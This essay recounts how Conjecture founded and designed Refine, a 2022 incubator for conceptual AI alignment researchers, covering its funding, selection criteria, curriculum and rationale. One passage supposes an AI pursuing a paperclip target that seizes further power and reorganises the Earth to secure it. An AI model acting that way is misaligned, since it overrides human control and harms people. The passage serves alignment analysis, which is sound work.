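# The founding and design of Refine, Conjecture's incubator for conceptual alignment research

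## Conjecture's plan for a research incubator in early 2022

Refine was a three-month paid programme for people who wanted to become independent AI alignment researchers with their own research ideas. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, a company in London, from August to October 2022. Five people took part in the only cohort. In November 2022, Shimi announced that he and Conjecture planned no others.

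AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people think they should do, roughly the definition that Kim (2023) borrows in *Alignment and Interpretability*. Much of the concern is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, and about the superintelligent systems that might follow it. People may be unable to check or correct such a system once it is running, so alignment researchers would like a solution before anyone builds one. In 2022 they had no solution that the field accepted, and they disagreed even about how to state the problem.

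### Conceptual, experimental and prosaic research

Shimi had divided alignment research into two kinds a year before Refine began, in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021). Conceptual research tries to clarify notions such as deception or power-seeking, then looks for solutions to the problems this reveals. Experimental research, which he called "applied", tests those ideas and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. He thought the field needed both, because people with only conceptual research would know in the abstract what to do but have no means of doing it in time, while people with only applied research would be good at building and studying models but wouldn't know what to be careful of.

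Prosaic alignment research assumes that someone will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods, and it can be either conceptual or experimental. In July 2022 Shimi explained the thinking behind Refine in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). A reader asked in the comments what "conceptual" meant, puzzled that one person could be a conceptual researcher and also work on prosaic alignment. Shimi gave the example of Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic alignment" and focuses on it, but whose work is mostly conceptual.

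In the comments on Shimi's 2021 post, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, had suggested classifying alignment research along two axes, prosaic versus novel AI and whiteboards versus code. MIRI's software experiments on ideas outside current machine learning, for example, were experimental but not prosaic. Refine was for conceptual work, whether or not it was prosaic, while Conjecture mainly aimed to do prosaic work, whether conceptual or experimental.

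*Can we safely automate alignment research* has since used "conceptual alignment research" more narrowly, for alignment research that neither experiments nor formal methods can evaluate. Shimi defined the term differently, but the narrower definition points to a practical difficulty that mattered for Refine. A newcomer with a conceptual idea often can't test it by experiment, and so depends on other people's judgement of whether it is any good.

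### The company and its launch

In its launch post of 8 April 2022, Conjecture (2022) named Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour as its founders. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, an open-source group that had trained and released large language models, or had been independent researchers, like Shimi. The company was for-profit and planned to sell products. Its investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick and John Collison, and Sam Bankman-Fried, and the founders kept complete control.

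Leahy explained the choice of venture capital the next day in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a question-and-answer session that Shimi opened on the forum LessWrong. The founders had wanted an investment of about eight digits immediately. Charitable funders in effective altruism, the movement that paid for much alignment research, were good at small and medium grants but generally uninterested in giving that much to an unproven team. Leahy added that the company might well have chosen differently if it had expected AGI to take longer and investors had attached more conditions to their money. The belief that AGI would come soon therefore helped determine the company's legal and financial form, as well as its research.

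That research had a stated priority. Conjecture's primary goal was prosaic alignment research, informed by the eventual problem of aligning superintelligence. The company assumed short timelines by default and thought it likely that the first AGI would use modern machine-learning architectures and learning methods. Its first research directions were:

- a new way of thinking about large language models, as simulators of many different text-producing processes instead of as agents with goals;
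- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, with methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters;
- the history and philosophy of alignment, which meant mapping the existing approaches, translating between them and going back to ideas that researchers had dropped too quickly.

The incubator came after this list as an addition, though it is close in spirit to the history and philosophy work. Conjecture wanted to host independent conceptual researchers who had funding from elsewhere, with Shimi managing them. The same structure would include an incubator where new conceptual researchers could propose and develop their own directions. The company expected to open applications in about a month. It argued that combining conceptual research, applied research and hosted independents would uncover promising bets that nobody was pursuing, and would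 bring the more abstract thinkers into contact with the experimenters.

During the launch session, someone asked whether the company would incubate less experienced people, such as student interns. Shimi answered that the incubator's goal was to "foster new conceptual alignment research bets" that could grow into full research directions, at Conjecture or elsewhere. He used "research bet" to mean an idea promising enough to try for a few months to see whether there is more in it. He said he would select mainly for proactivity and warned that experience in alignment could even be a drawback.

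Another questioner asked how the commercial side would interact with the incubator. Leahy replied that the incubator "has absolutely nothing to do with our for profit work", and that Conjecture would not restrict what the independent researchers studied as long as the alignment community found it useful and interesting. This was a strong commitment from a company with its own research agenda. A charitable fund later paid for the first cohort, which is consistent with Leahy's statement that the incubator was separate from the for-profit work.

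Leahy also said he wanted the company to be able, in five years, to turn a billion dollars reliably and repeatedly into many teams of three to ten people working on alignment bets in parallel. He expected a shortage of talented people to be by far the biggest obstacle, and said the company was working on pipelines to ease it. He did not name the incubator in that answer, but a programme that could help newcomers develop their own research directions is the sort of programme such a plan needs. That would explain why a company with a prosaic agenda was willing to host an incubator that wasn't limited to prosaic research.

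### Where the idea came from

In Conjecture's July post, Shimi wrote that Refine came mostly from his frustration with how little conceptual alignment research was growing, and from a project for an independent lab with Jessica Cooper. He added that Conjecture's management had been excited about the idea since before he officially joined.

Shimi expressed this frustration in August 2021. He had earlier proposed a journal or conference for alignment research, and critics had replied that machine-learning conferences were becoming more welcoming to safety papers. He came to think that he and his critics had been talking about different things. The conferences were becoming more open to experimental work, but they almost never published conceptual work outside their workshops. He concluded that almost all the recent gains in field-building had gone to the experimental side.

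His explanation was partly historical. Around 2014 MIRI was, as he put it, pretty much the whole field, and its work was conceptual, so anyone who wanted to run experiments had to push against it. By 2021 experimental research was far ahead in people, publications and prestige, but Shimi thought that some researchers were still pushing against conceptual work. Experimental research also had structural advantages, since it was part of machine learning, had recognisable methods and used skills that universities teach. Conceptual research relied on the few newcomers who had struggled through the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, for long enough to work out what was going on.

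In the comments on *What I Learned Running Refine*, his November 2022 retrospective, Shimi recalled that when he conceived Refine, most of the other programmes did not exist or were not well established. He said that non-Americans had no programme they could join in person, and that no programme spent a significant amount of its time on conceptual alignment.

The link between Cooper's project and Refine is harder to trace. *April 2023*, the payout report of the Long-Term Future Fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a grant of $234,121 to Jessica Cooper, decided in March 2022, to try out a new organisation in London that hoped to multiply the number of AI safety researchers by ten. The fund makes grants for projects meant to improve the long-term future, many of them in AI safety. Shimi wrote in July that it was also paying for Refine's first cohort. Neither Shimi nor the fund describes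 Cooper's grant as money for Refine, though the shared funder, the shared city and Cooper's part in the idea suggest a connection. No entry for 2022 names Refine, but this is weak evidence either way, because the report lists many grantees as anonymous and 52 grantees asked to have no public report.

### The programmes that already existed

By the time Refine had chosen its cohort, several other programmes were bringing people into alignment research. Shimi said he was excited about all of them, but that none quite addressed the lack of varied conceptual research.

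SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, mattered most to his argument. It began with a trial in late 2021, described in SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, with Hubinger, an established alignment researcher, as the only mentor. In the last phase, each participant wrote a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post from a set Hubinger had picked. For the second round, in the summer of 2022, SERI offered a choice of mentors in Berkeley, California, and applicants answered questions specific to the mentor they wanted. This was the first full-scale programme, with 31 scholars and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow*, a profile of a former scholar. The Long-Term Future Fund supported it with $316,000.

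Shimi called this the "accelerated PhD" model, in which a newcomer works under an established researcher on that researcher's research direction. He granted that mentorship had obvious benefits, but objected that the newcomer also absorbs the mentor's ontological commitments (assumptions about what the problem consists of), which make other approaches harder to see. On this view, MATS could add many people to existing agendas but produce few new ones.

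Shimi's complaints about the other three were more particular:

- AI Safety Camp, which gathers newcomers around research projects, had lacked detailed feedback from generalist mentors (people able to comment on any approach) in its earlier editions. The latest edition, which Shimi had helped with, had moved to the apprenticeship model and so had the same weakness as MATS.
- PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences, did aim at diversity. It did not set out directly to produce conceptual alignment researchers, or necessarily new approaches, though Shimi thought its fellows would be good candidates for later Refine cohorts.
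- AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course, so it taught people and did not produce research. Shimi also thought that the ontological commitments of Richard Ngo, who designed its curriculum, coloured it strongly.

SERI wanted MATS applicants to understand the field about as well as someone who had finished AGI Safety Fundamentals. A newcomer who took the standard route would therefore learn one researcher's picture of the problem on the course and then work within another's at MATS. This is roughly what worried Shimi, although the arrangement doesn't show that people came out of it unable to think about the problem in other ways.

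Refine also differed less from MATS than the label "accelerated PhD" suggests. In the comments on Conjecture's retrospective, a participant in the MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended and more concerned with diversity than later rounds, which focused more on apprenticeship. The participant had found this helpful at the time but did not know whether it was intentional. This is one person's recollection, and it seems slightly at odds with the pilot's final phase, which was spent rewriting posts that Hubinger had selected, though the earlier weeks may have been freer. Another commenter thought that some MATS mentors encouraged new agendas, but that this varied a lot by mentor.

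In 2021 Shimi had complained mainly that too few people did conceptual work and that nobody was making it easier to start. A year later MATS, whose stated aim was to get more people working on alignment theory, was taking six times as many participants as Refine. So although Refine's stated purpose still included increasing the number of researchers, the main argument for it was now that it would add variety.

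### An experiment that Conjecture promised to scale

In the July post, Shimi presented Refine as an experiment within Conjecture, a tentative way to turn resources into unexplored research directions and into more and better conceptual researchers. If it produced exciting work and people, Conjecture would prioritise repeating, improving and expanding the programme, and possibly decentralising it. If it did not, Conjecture would learn what it could from the failure and try other options. Shimi did not specify how many researchers or research directions would count as success, so the decision to continue would depend on someone's judgement of what was exciting.

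The plan was in some tension with Conjecture's belief that AGI would arrive soon, which gave the company reason to prefer work that would produce results faster than training researchers. Someone who joined Refine in August 2022 would finish in October, look for funding, and spend some months finding out whether their idea was worth anything before others could build on it. Conjecture also expected AGI to come out of modern machine learning, so a participant who studied a quite different kind of system would, on the company's own forecast, probably be preparing for the wrong kind of AI.

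In July 2022, Shimi drew the opposite conclusion from short timelines. He thought the field needed new approaches because none of the current ones looked like a full solution, and with less time left they looked even less sufficient. Short timelines make a new approach more valuable only if it arrives quickly. Refine was at least quick, since it lasted three months, far less than a doctorate, and participants were to spend most of that time producing ideas. But Shimi had no earlier cohort to show whether newcomers could find an original research direction that fast. By November he thought that short timelines counted against field-building, at least for someone who, like him, had his own plan for solving the problem.

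## The call for applicants and the first cohort

Shimi opened applications on 15 April 2022, according to *Refine*, LessWrong's index of posts about the programme. This was about three weeks earlier than Conjecture had planned when it launched. He offered to help fellows find research bets, formulate them and get funding to pursue them.

Each fellow was supposed to finish the three months with one research bet that was promising enough to fund and that they could investigate for another six months. Under the April plan, fellows would spend the first month learning what existing approaches assumed and the next two coming up with ideas, testing them, and revising or discarding them. By July, Shimi had shortened the introductory part.

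This goal was modest in one way, since a fellow didn't need to have shown that the idea was right. But the idea had to be new, and a grantmaker had to like it. These requirements may conflict, because grantmakers usually find an unfamiliar approach harder to judge than an extension of a familiar one.

### Relentless resourcefulness

Shimi based his first criterion on researchers he admired. He named the alignment researchers John Wentworth, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Steve Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy, and added good researchers he had known during his PhD. He thought they all kept trying different approaches to a question until they found the answer. He also thought they could work while confused, without accepting the confusion or hiding from it behind "premature formalization".

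Shimi wanted people who could tolerate not having a definition of what they were studying while they worked towards a good one. For example, a researcher who isn't sure what it would mean for an AI system to deceive someone might choose a mathematical definition on the first day and start proving theorems. If that definition left out whatever makes deception dangerous, the theorems would be about something else, even though proving them would feel like progress.

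Shimi called this trait being "relentlessly resourceful", a phrase he took from Paul Graham, co-founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator. In *Relentlessly Resourceful*, Graham (2009) used it to describe a good startup founder. He argued that determination isn't enough, because the difficulties in any interesting field are new and nobody can know beforehand which ones determination will overcome, so a founder has to keep trying different things. Shimi applied the phrase to someone who would lead a new research agenda and change it as needed.

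Graham did not think the phrase described success in every kind of work. Being resourceful implies that the obstacles are external, as they generally are for a startup. In writing and painting they are mostly internal, so he recommended being "actively curious" instead. Conceptual research seems at least as close to writing as to running a company, since researchers often get stuck because they misunderstand their own question. But Graham added in a note that times of almost pure discovery, when curiosity is what matters, are only a small part of research, as they are of startups. He probably would not have objected much to Shimi borrowing the phrase.

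A more serious weakness is that Shimi started from people who had succeeded. If every good researcher he knew was persistent, persistence may well be necessary, but this doesn't show how many equally persistent people spent years on alignment without making progress. Persistence is therefore a reasonable basis for turning away people who give up easily, but a weaker one for predicting who will do well.

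It was also unclear whether such people would apply. One commenter on the announcement thought that the intelligence and initiative Shimi wanted were rare and largely fixed early in life, and that many people who had them would already be on profitable career paths by the end of university. The commenter suggested recruiting young people who were already remarkably successful. But Graham, after four years of trying to teach resourcefulness, thought many people could learn it, particularly young people who had always been under some kind of authority. If he was right, Refine could have taken some applicants who didn't yet show much resourcefulness and tried to bring it out, but Shimi put it first among his conditions for entry.

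### Curiosity beyond the field

Shimi also wanted people who were curious about topics that alignment researchers did not usually discuss, because he thought new ideas often came from unexpected places. When Conjecture launched, he had written under his forum name, adamShimi, that he would look for people excited about sources of evidence that nobody had fully used.

He illustrated this with a story from *The Art of Game Design* (2008), by the game designer Jesse Schell. Schell met a professional juggler who could do tricks that nobody else did, and who advised him to look for inspiration everywhere except other jugglers. The juggler had learned one move from a ballet in New York, another from geese taking off from a lake in Maine, and a third from a paper punch machine on Long Island. Other jugglers tried to copy his moves, but when one of them did the ballet move, it looked wrong. The juggler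 explained that they could copy his moves but not the inspiration behind them.

The lesson for alignment would be that someone who learns the field only by reading other alignment researchers will tend to produce variations on those researchers' work. Someone who already knows another subject well is more likely to bring in an idea that the field lacks.

The juggler, however, was already a professional, and he could see a usable move in a flock of geese because he knew what hands and balls can do. Another commenter on the announcement made a similar point, citing popular books on learning from memory: people rarely transfer skills between fields unless they have mastered the first one. The commenter suggested that Refine might look for masters of other subjects. Shimi had asked only for curiosity about other topics, which is much easier to find than mastery and may be much less useful.

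### What applicants needed to know about alignment

Shimi thought that experience in alignment could help or hinder applicants. Someone who knew the main concepts would learn faster and could start having ideas sooner. But they might also have absorbed a sense of which ideas were sensible, and would then discard the odd ones before examining them. He had the same worry about ontological commitments in the apprenticeship model.

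The programme would therefore teach fellows who needed them the core ideas "according to me", as Shimi put it. Newcomers would still learn the field from one person's account, though he was not recruiting for an agenda of his own.

In Conjecture's July post, he put the criteria in order of priority:

1. being relentlessly resourceful;
2. having access to "weird and different ideas and frames";
3. understanding the alignment problem.

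Shimi put understanding last because he assumed that anyone who cared enough to apply had at least the minimum. His order for the other two traits is less obvious. Refine was supposed to add variety to the field, yet the trait he ranked first, willingness to work on an idea for months, has nothing to do with variety, and a mentor at MATS would presumably want it as well. The ranking makes sense only if people with that trait are scarcer than unusual ideas, and Shimi didn't say whether he believed they were.

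### How people applied

Applicants filled in an online form, and Shimi reviewed the forms as they came in. Applicants could usually expect a first response after a week and a decision after about a month, with a work task in between. The announcement does not describe the task, which was presumably the best opportunity to see how someone behaved when stuck on a problem. Asked in the comments about applicants under 18, the organisers said they would probably not accept them, but might make an exception for "really brilliant" ones.

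Shimi did not give the number of applicants in the announcement, the July post or his November retrospective, so it is hard to know how much choice he had. Five good people from two hundred applicants would be some evidence about the criteria, but five from twelve would mostly reflect who happened to see the call.

In July, Shimi explained how he planned to judge people. He quoted a passage from Nassim Nicholas Taleb's *The Black Swan* about those who work for years without visible results and suffer from other people's disrespect. Shimi thought that the anxiety of constant evaluation was harmful, but that a programme like Refine could not do without tests. He decided to evaluate people when selecting them and again when reviewing the programme afterwards. In between, he would only try to help the fellows do their best. This made selection more important, because he did not plan to reassess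 his choices during the three months.

### Pay, housing and location

Shimi planned for four or five fellows, starting in July or August and finishing in September or October, and expected further cohorts to follow. The position was full-time, in Conjecture's London offices. Fellows would get:

- return travel to London, housing, and public transport within the city;
- a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, for meals and other spending;
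- a desk and the use of the company's conference rooms;
- formal opportunities to discuss their research with Conjecture's researchers and engineers, and chances to meet other alignment researchers in London;
- help with finding funders and writing grant proposals.

MATS paid more that summer than Refine, whose stipend came to about $9,000 over three months. The MATS call for applicants, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022), offered $6,000 for completing an initial training and research sprint, then $16,000 at the end of eight weeks in Berkeley, with accommodation and other expenses covered. The sums aren't quite comparable, since only Shimi's figure for Refine is explicitly after tax.

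MATS also accepted international students, who would enter the United States on a business visa. So by the time Refine's first cohort started, non-Americans could, at least in principle, join another programme in person.

The cohort began in France and moved to London later. In the July post, Shimi attributed this to "administrative reasons". When a reader asked about remote participation, he replied that the whole programme would be in person, and that a big reason for starting in France was that part of it would otherwise have had to be remote. He did not specify the administrative problem, but an obvious guess is permission to stay and work in the United Kingdom, since none of the five fellows was British.

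Refine was stricter about working in person than Conjecture, which hosted it. In adamShimi's launch session, Leahy had strongly encouraged staff to work in person but had not required it, and some could not move to London. Shimi gave no reason for the stricter rule, but being in the same place would make it easier to give fellows frequent feedback on half-formed ideas, which was most of what Refine offered.

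### Independence from Conjecture

In the announcement, Shimi made Leahy's assurance about the incubator more specific. He promised that fellows would not have to work on Conjecture's research agendas or collaborate with the company afterwards. He wanted research bets that he would not have thought of himself, rather than people to work on his own ideas.

At the launch, though, he had said that some of the bets might continue at Conjecture. In July he added that the organisers would help fellows get funding or jobs, and named Conjecture as a possible employer. This doesn't break the promise, since fellows didn't have to work there. But Conjecture could still benefit, because it would have seen five possible recruits at work for three months while a charitable fund paid for the programme.

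The promise also covered only obligations. A fellow who hoped for a job at Conjecture had some reason to choose a topic it would like, even if nobody asked them to. Fellows would work in its offices and talk to its staff, and their only mentor led one of its research teams. There is no evidence that this changed what any of the five worked on. At least two of them later received funding elsewhere. Bergal and colleagues list a $50,182 grant to Paul Bricman in November 2022 for a year's project on AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, and a $30,000 grant to Tamsin Leake in February 2023 for six months of research on formal alignment and the foundations of agency.

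### The five fellows

Shimi selected Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four were from continental Europe and one was from Southeast Asia, and he found it interesting that none was British or American. Two had "a deep interaction with the field", two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new to it. He did not say who was who. Chin may have been the newcomer, judging by the 13 August LessWrong post "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", but people with years of experience write similar posts too.

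Four of the five had already thought a good deal about alignment, although Shimi had ranked understanding of the problem last and had warned that experience could get in the way. The two who had thought about it on their own were perhaps closest to what he wanted, since they had worked without a mentor's picture of the problem. The two with deep ties to the field were the most likely to have absorbed its assumptions. Shimi had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, where most people have thought about alignment before.

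In the July post, Shimi didn't say what the five had studied or worked on before. Their regions are weak evidence of their intellectual backgrounds, because someone in Prague or Singapore can learn alignment from the same forum posts as someone in Berkeley. Shimi's second criterion was access to unusual ideas, but the facts he published about the fellows don't show whether they met it. He also described no attempt to record how each of them saw the alignment problem on arrival. Such a record would have made it possible to tell later whether Refine had preserved, produced or weakened unusual views.

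The criteria also left out some traits that a fellow would need after October. An independent researcher has to be willing to live on short grants, often alone, and has to want to start on alignment right away instead of studying for another year. A resourceful person with strange ideas might not want to do either. In Conjecture's November retrospective, Shimi included both among the traits he should have selected for much more strongly.

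## The July 2022 model of how to diversify research

In Conjecture's July post, Shimi argued for Refine from the state of the field and from the history of science. The argument has four steps:

1. None of the current approaches to alignment looks like a full solution.
2. Many important discoveries, especially where evidence was hard to get, came from people who approached a problem in different ways and each revealed part of the answer.
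3. Alignment is a problem of this kind.
4. The field therefore needs many more people, working in more varied ways.

He then narrowed the conclusion to conceptual researchers, because he thought they produced most of the field's variety and were hard to find.

Shimi could accept the first step without thinking that existing work was wasted. The day after Conjecture launched, he had written in Conjecture's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he wouldn't bet on any current proposal, but that the field was still making progress through productive mistakes, approaches that fail as full solutions but reveal something later work can build on. The phrase comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction".

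One of Shimi's examples was Steve Byrnes's research, which assumes that AGI will use learning algorithms like the brain's. Shimi doubted that such an AI would arrive first. But he thought Byrnes had found a robust way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment, which could be useful even if the assumption was wrong.

### A case from the history of chemistry

For the second step, Shimi referred readers to *Is Water H2O?* (2012), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang. A week later he retold two of Chang's cases, including electrolysis, in *Levels of Pluralism* (2022).

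When experimenters passed an electric current through water, hydrogen came out at one wire and oxygen at the other. The obvious explanation was that the current split water molecules. But then both gases should have appeared in the same place, and they appeared as much as a few inches apart. Chemists offered several explanations:

- Ritter thought nothing was splitting. Positive electricity combined with water to make oxygen and negative electricity combined with it to make hydrogen, so water was an element after all.
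- Monge thought the current drew one component out of the water around each wire and left a surplus of the other.
- Others thought the electricity seized one part of a molecule and carried it invisibly to the opposite wire.
- Grotthuss thought the molecules formed a chain between the wires and swapped partners along it, so that gas escaped only at the ends.

The question rested on a mistake, since the current acts on ions (charged particles) already in the water. Svante Arrhenius worked this out by drawing on three rival systems. He took the idea of charged ions from Berzelius and the idea that molecules split spontaneously from Clausius, while Faraday had weakened the habit of explaining everything by electrostatic attraction. Chang argues that if one of these systems had held a monopoly, Arrhenius could not have made his breakthrough, at least not in the way he did.

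This example illustrates the second step well, but it is weaker support than Refine needed. Chang praises chemists for tolerating variety that already existed, whereas Shimi wanted to deliberately create more. The chemists also took about eighty years, while Shimi was writing for people who expected AGI in 5 to 15 years. He had conceded in April that fundamental science was usually far too slow for such a deadline. He proposed speeding it up, for instance by studying what had held earlier sciences back and removing those obstacles.

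Shimi himself named some successes that came without much variety. Newtonian mechanics made a great deal of progress with one approach. Comparative linguists have reconstructed much of the sound system of Proto-Indo-European, the lost ancestor of most European languages, with what seemed to him a single method.

The argument depends heavily on its third step, that alignment resembles electrolysis more than mechanics. Shimi had reasons to think alignment was hard, but one good approach can still solve a hard problem. In *Levels of Pluralism* he proposed criteria for when variety helps, then wrote that making them precise enough to apply to alignment was a "massive" next step. He published this a few days before the first cohort was due to start.

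### Shapes of mind

Shimi's criteria use a geometric picture in which a research problem is a space with a great many dimensions and pieces of evidence are objects in it, some in rich clusters and some far apart. Nobody can think in so many dimensions, so researchers work with a simplified view that keeps only some of them. Shimi called such a view an operationalization, meaning all the choices someone makes to turn a general problem into a concrete one. Prosaic alignment is an example, since it fixes what kind of AI the problem is about.

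In a simplified three-dimensional example, suppose two pieces of evidence lie at (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 9). A researcher who ignores the third coordinate sees a single object at (1, 2), while one who ignores the first sees two objects far apart, at (2, 0) and (2, 9). Neither has made an error, but only the second can notice a difference to explain.

In August 2022, after discussing the July post with others, Shimi added the idea of a "shape of mind", the group of similar simplifications that a person tends to favour. Education is one source. He thought John Wentworth approached alignment like a statistical physicist and Paul Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, and that they therefore noticed different things. Deep knowledge of a subject also matters. So does personal history, because people who grew up outside a set of assumptions can spot them more easily. Refine was looking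 for shapes of mind unlike those already in the field.

This explains why Shimi disliked it when alignment researchers asked, as they sometimes do, whom they would most like to have ten copies of. Ten copies of anyone, however clever, would all think the same way and soon run out of new evidence to find.

In this picture, the value of variety also depends on where the evidence lies. If it all lies in one rich cluster, everyone should go there. If there are several clusters, researchers should pursue several approaches, and if several simplifications each reveal a fair amount, researchers should keep using all of them, even when one is clearly the best. Shimi was much more doubtful about letting people vary the problem itself, because they would drift towards easier problems. That is fine for general progress but doesn't help when one specific problem has to be solved. He therefore wanted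 fellows to all work on alignment but differ in how they saw and attacked it.

The picture illustrates his view but is not evidence for it. He believed that the evidence about alignment was widely dispersed, but nobody can count the clusters in advance. He deliberately left psychology and sociology out of the model, including whether a field has enough people to pursue many approaches at once, and admitted that these might matter too much to ignore. Alignment was a small field in 2022, so each additional approach risked leaving the others with too few people.

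### Three obstacles for newcomers

In his July post for Conjecture, Shimi blamed three obstacles for the field's lack of this variety. He did not match each one to a part of Refine, but the correspondence is fairly clear.

The first was the ontological commitments that newcomers absorb from their mentors, the reason he had objected to the apprenticeship model. Refine addressed this with a generalist mentor, who would comment on fellows' ideas without having a research agenda for them to join.

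Another was a set of mistaken beliefs about what a conceptual researcher has to know, which he found among both newcomers and the people running programmes. They thought a researcher must have read all the earlier work, but he thought the field had more breadth than depth and that a few key ideas mattered more. They thought a researcher must master mathematics and philosophy, though a lot of good conceptual work uses only the basics of either. They also thought a researcher needed a background in machine learning, which he believed people could pick up as needed. So Refine asked for little prior knowledge and taught a small number of ideas quickly.

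The last obstacle was that people starting alone got almost no feedback. Even established researchers got little on the Alignment Forum. Most useful comments came from asking other researchers directly, and newcomers usually didn't know any. Without feedback, people found it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their work was relevant to the central problem. Refine offered ten weeks of regular discussion.

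These remedies partly conflict. Mentors also pass on their assumptions through feedback, so a programme that gives newcomers much more feedback, all from one person, may recreate the first obstacle while removing the last.

### Two weeks of teaching

Before the programme started, the fellows were to discuss in a reading group five posts by the established researchers Andrew Critch, John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. Shimi chose the posts because they presented different views of alignment. Critch, for example, wrote about failures involving many AI systems, while Hubinger asked how anyone could become confident that a particular machine-learning system is safe.

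The taught part lasted two weeks, about half as long as Shimi had planned in April. He did not explain the change, but it fits his worry about teaching people to see the problem in only one way. He wanted to direct fellows towards the core questions and still leave them "a lot of margin for innovation".

The first week covered the history and philosophy of science, including productive mistakes, the value of pursuing several approaches at once, and epistemological vigilance. Shimi had explained the last of these in June, in Conjecture's *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, as the habit of spelling out and questioning the assumptions behind one's concepts, models and experiments. He took the term from the French sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron, who had borrowed it from the philosopher Gaston Bachelard. Without this habit, a researcher might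 invent three categories, ask children to sort their games into them, and treat the result as proof that the categories were real.

Shimi listed six assumptions that usually serve scientists and engineers well but that he thought alignment researchers had to question:

- The problem has known limits, as when the designer of a bridge knows roughly what load it must bear.
- Researchers can examine the thing they are studying. In 2022 nobody had an AGI to examine.
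- They can fail safely and try again, as the Apollo engineers did with parts that kept breaking.
- They can estimate how the system will behave later by averaging over what it might do now.
- They can study the system apart from the rest of the world.
- The system responds to interference in a simple way, without finding another route to the same result.

Other fields lack one or more of these. Shimi thought alignment was unusual because all six were in doubt at once and the doubts make each other worse. If nobody can say how bad a first failure would be, researchers can't rely on trial and error. They then can't wait until an AGI exists to study it directly, because the first attempt might go wrong.

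The second week covered the epistemology of alignment, meaning how people can know anything about the problem. It included a map of conceptual research and Shimi's description of what the approaches have in common, "unbounded atomic optimization". He published the description on 29 July in Conjecture's *Abstracting The Hardness of Alignment* (2022). Optimization here means pushing the world towards some set of states. It is unbounded if it is finite but has no known limit, and atomic if nobody can in practice stop it before it finishes.

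He gave the example of a system with the goal of producing 20 billion paperclips a year in the United States, about twice the current output by his figures. The system could reach this target without doing anything drastic. But if it must also be nearly certain of reaching the target and staying there, it has a reason to use any further power it gains to secure the result, for example by reorganising the Earth around paperclip production.

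Shimi wanted an abstract description so that people could fill in the details differently. If the optimization comes from neural networks, the result is prosaic alignment. If it comes from algorithms like the brain's, the result is Byrnes's research, and if it comes from the whole economy, the result is close to Critch's. A fellow could look for a combination nobody had tried and still be working on the same problem.

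### Ten weeks of proposing and closing ideas

For the remaining ten weeks, fellows would repeat a short cycle of coming up with an idea, exploring it and discussing it with the mentor. They would ask what the idea assumed, what was interesting about it even if it was mistaken, and where it failed. The idea would then be closed or left open.

An idea could be closed because it was irrelevant, nobody saw how to improve or extend it, or it was relevant but not a priority. The fellow then wrote something about it and started a new one. If the idea stayed open, the fellow repeated the cycle using the directions that came out of the discussion.

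A fellow might, for instance, propose limiting how much an AI system may change the world in a day. The discussion might show that the proposal assumes someone can measure such changes, and raise the worry that a system could do great harm through a change that looks small. If neither of them could see a way around this, they would stop work on the idea. The written account might still help someone else work on measurement or avoid repeating the attempt, which is how the cycle was meant to make mistakes productive.

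The pace suited people who get attached to their first idea or polish it for months before showing anyone, but it may have been less suited to ideas that take a long time to show promise. Some of Shimi's favourite historical examples looked poor for a long time, including Copernicus's model of the solar system, which at first predicted observations no better than Ptolemy's. A mentor who asked after a week or two whether such an idea had a clear way forward might well have ended work on it. Shimi did not specify who would make that decision, but as the only mentor he presumably had a lot of influence.

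At the end, fellows would write up their research and receive comments from established researchers.

### Could a mentor be neutral?

A generalist mentor had to understand alignment well enough to give useful feedback. Shimi hoped such mentors would minimise ontological commitments "while still biasing the work towards the hard problem". They would also save time for the few established conceptual researchers. He thought the role would suit people doing the kind of work his epistemology team did at Conjecture.

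Shimi's two aims are difficult to achieve together. To steer people towards the hard problem, a mentor needs a view of what it is, and that view is itself an ontological commitment. Shimi had a strong one. In Conjecture's June post, he told readers that they only had to consider his doubts about the six assumptions, not accept them. But in an appendix he gave the company's own position, that all six would fail by default. A fellow who thought that developers could safely learn from trial and error was free to argue for it, but would be disagreeing with both Shimi and Conjecture.

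Unbounded atomic optimization has a similar effect. Shimi warned that people who start from machine learning may solve bounded-optimization problems that are irrelevant to the real danger. A fellow who expected the danger to come from systems with ordinary limits would have had trouble presenting that as a view about alignment.

Still, an abstract description of a problem commits people to much less than a research agenda does. Shimi's description fits work as different as Byrnes's and Critch's, whereas a student of either would normally learn only one way of working. It is plausible that Refine passed on fewer commitments than an apprenticeship would, but not that it passed on none. Shimi had complained that Richard Ngo's commitments influenced the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and the same complaint applies to his own two weeks.

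The mentor's position also complicated Shimi's plan to spare fellows the anxiety of being judged while they worked, because the person who discussed whether to close their ideas would also write the review of the programme and help them find jobs. The passage Shimi quoted from Taleb raises a further difficulty, because a review after three months can't distinguish someone whose work will prove valuable years later from someone with nothing to offer. Shimi admitted he had no perfect solution.

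### Whether to push for variety at all

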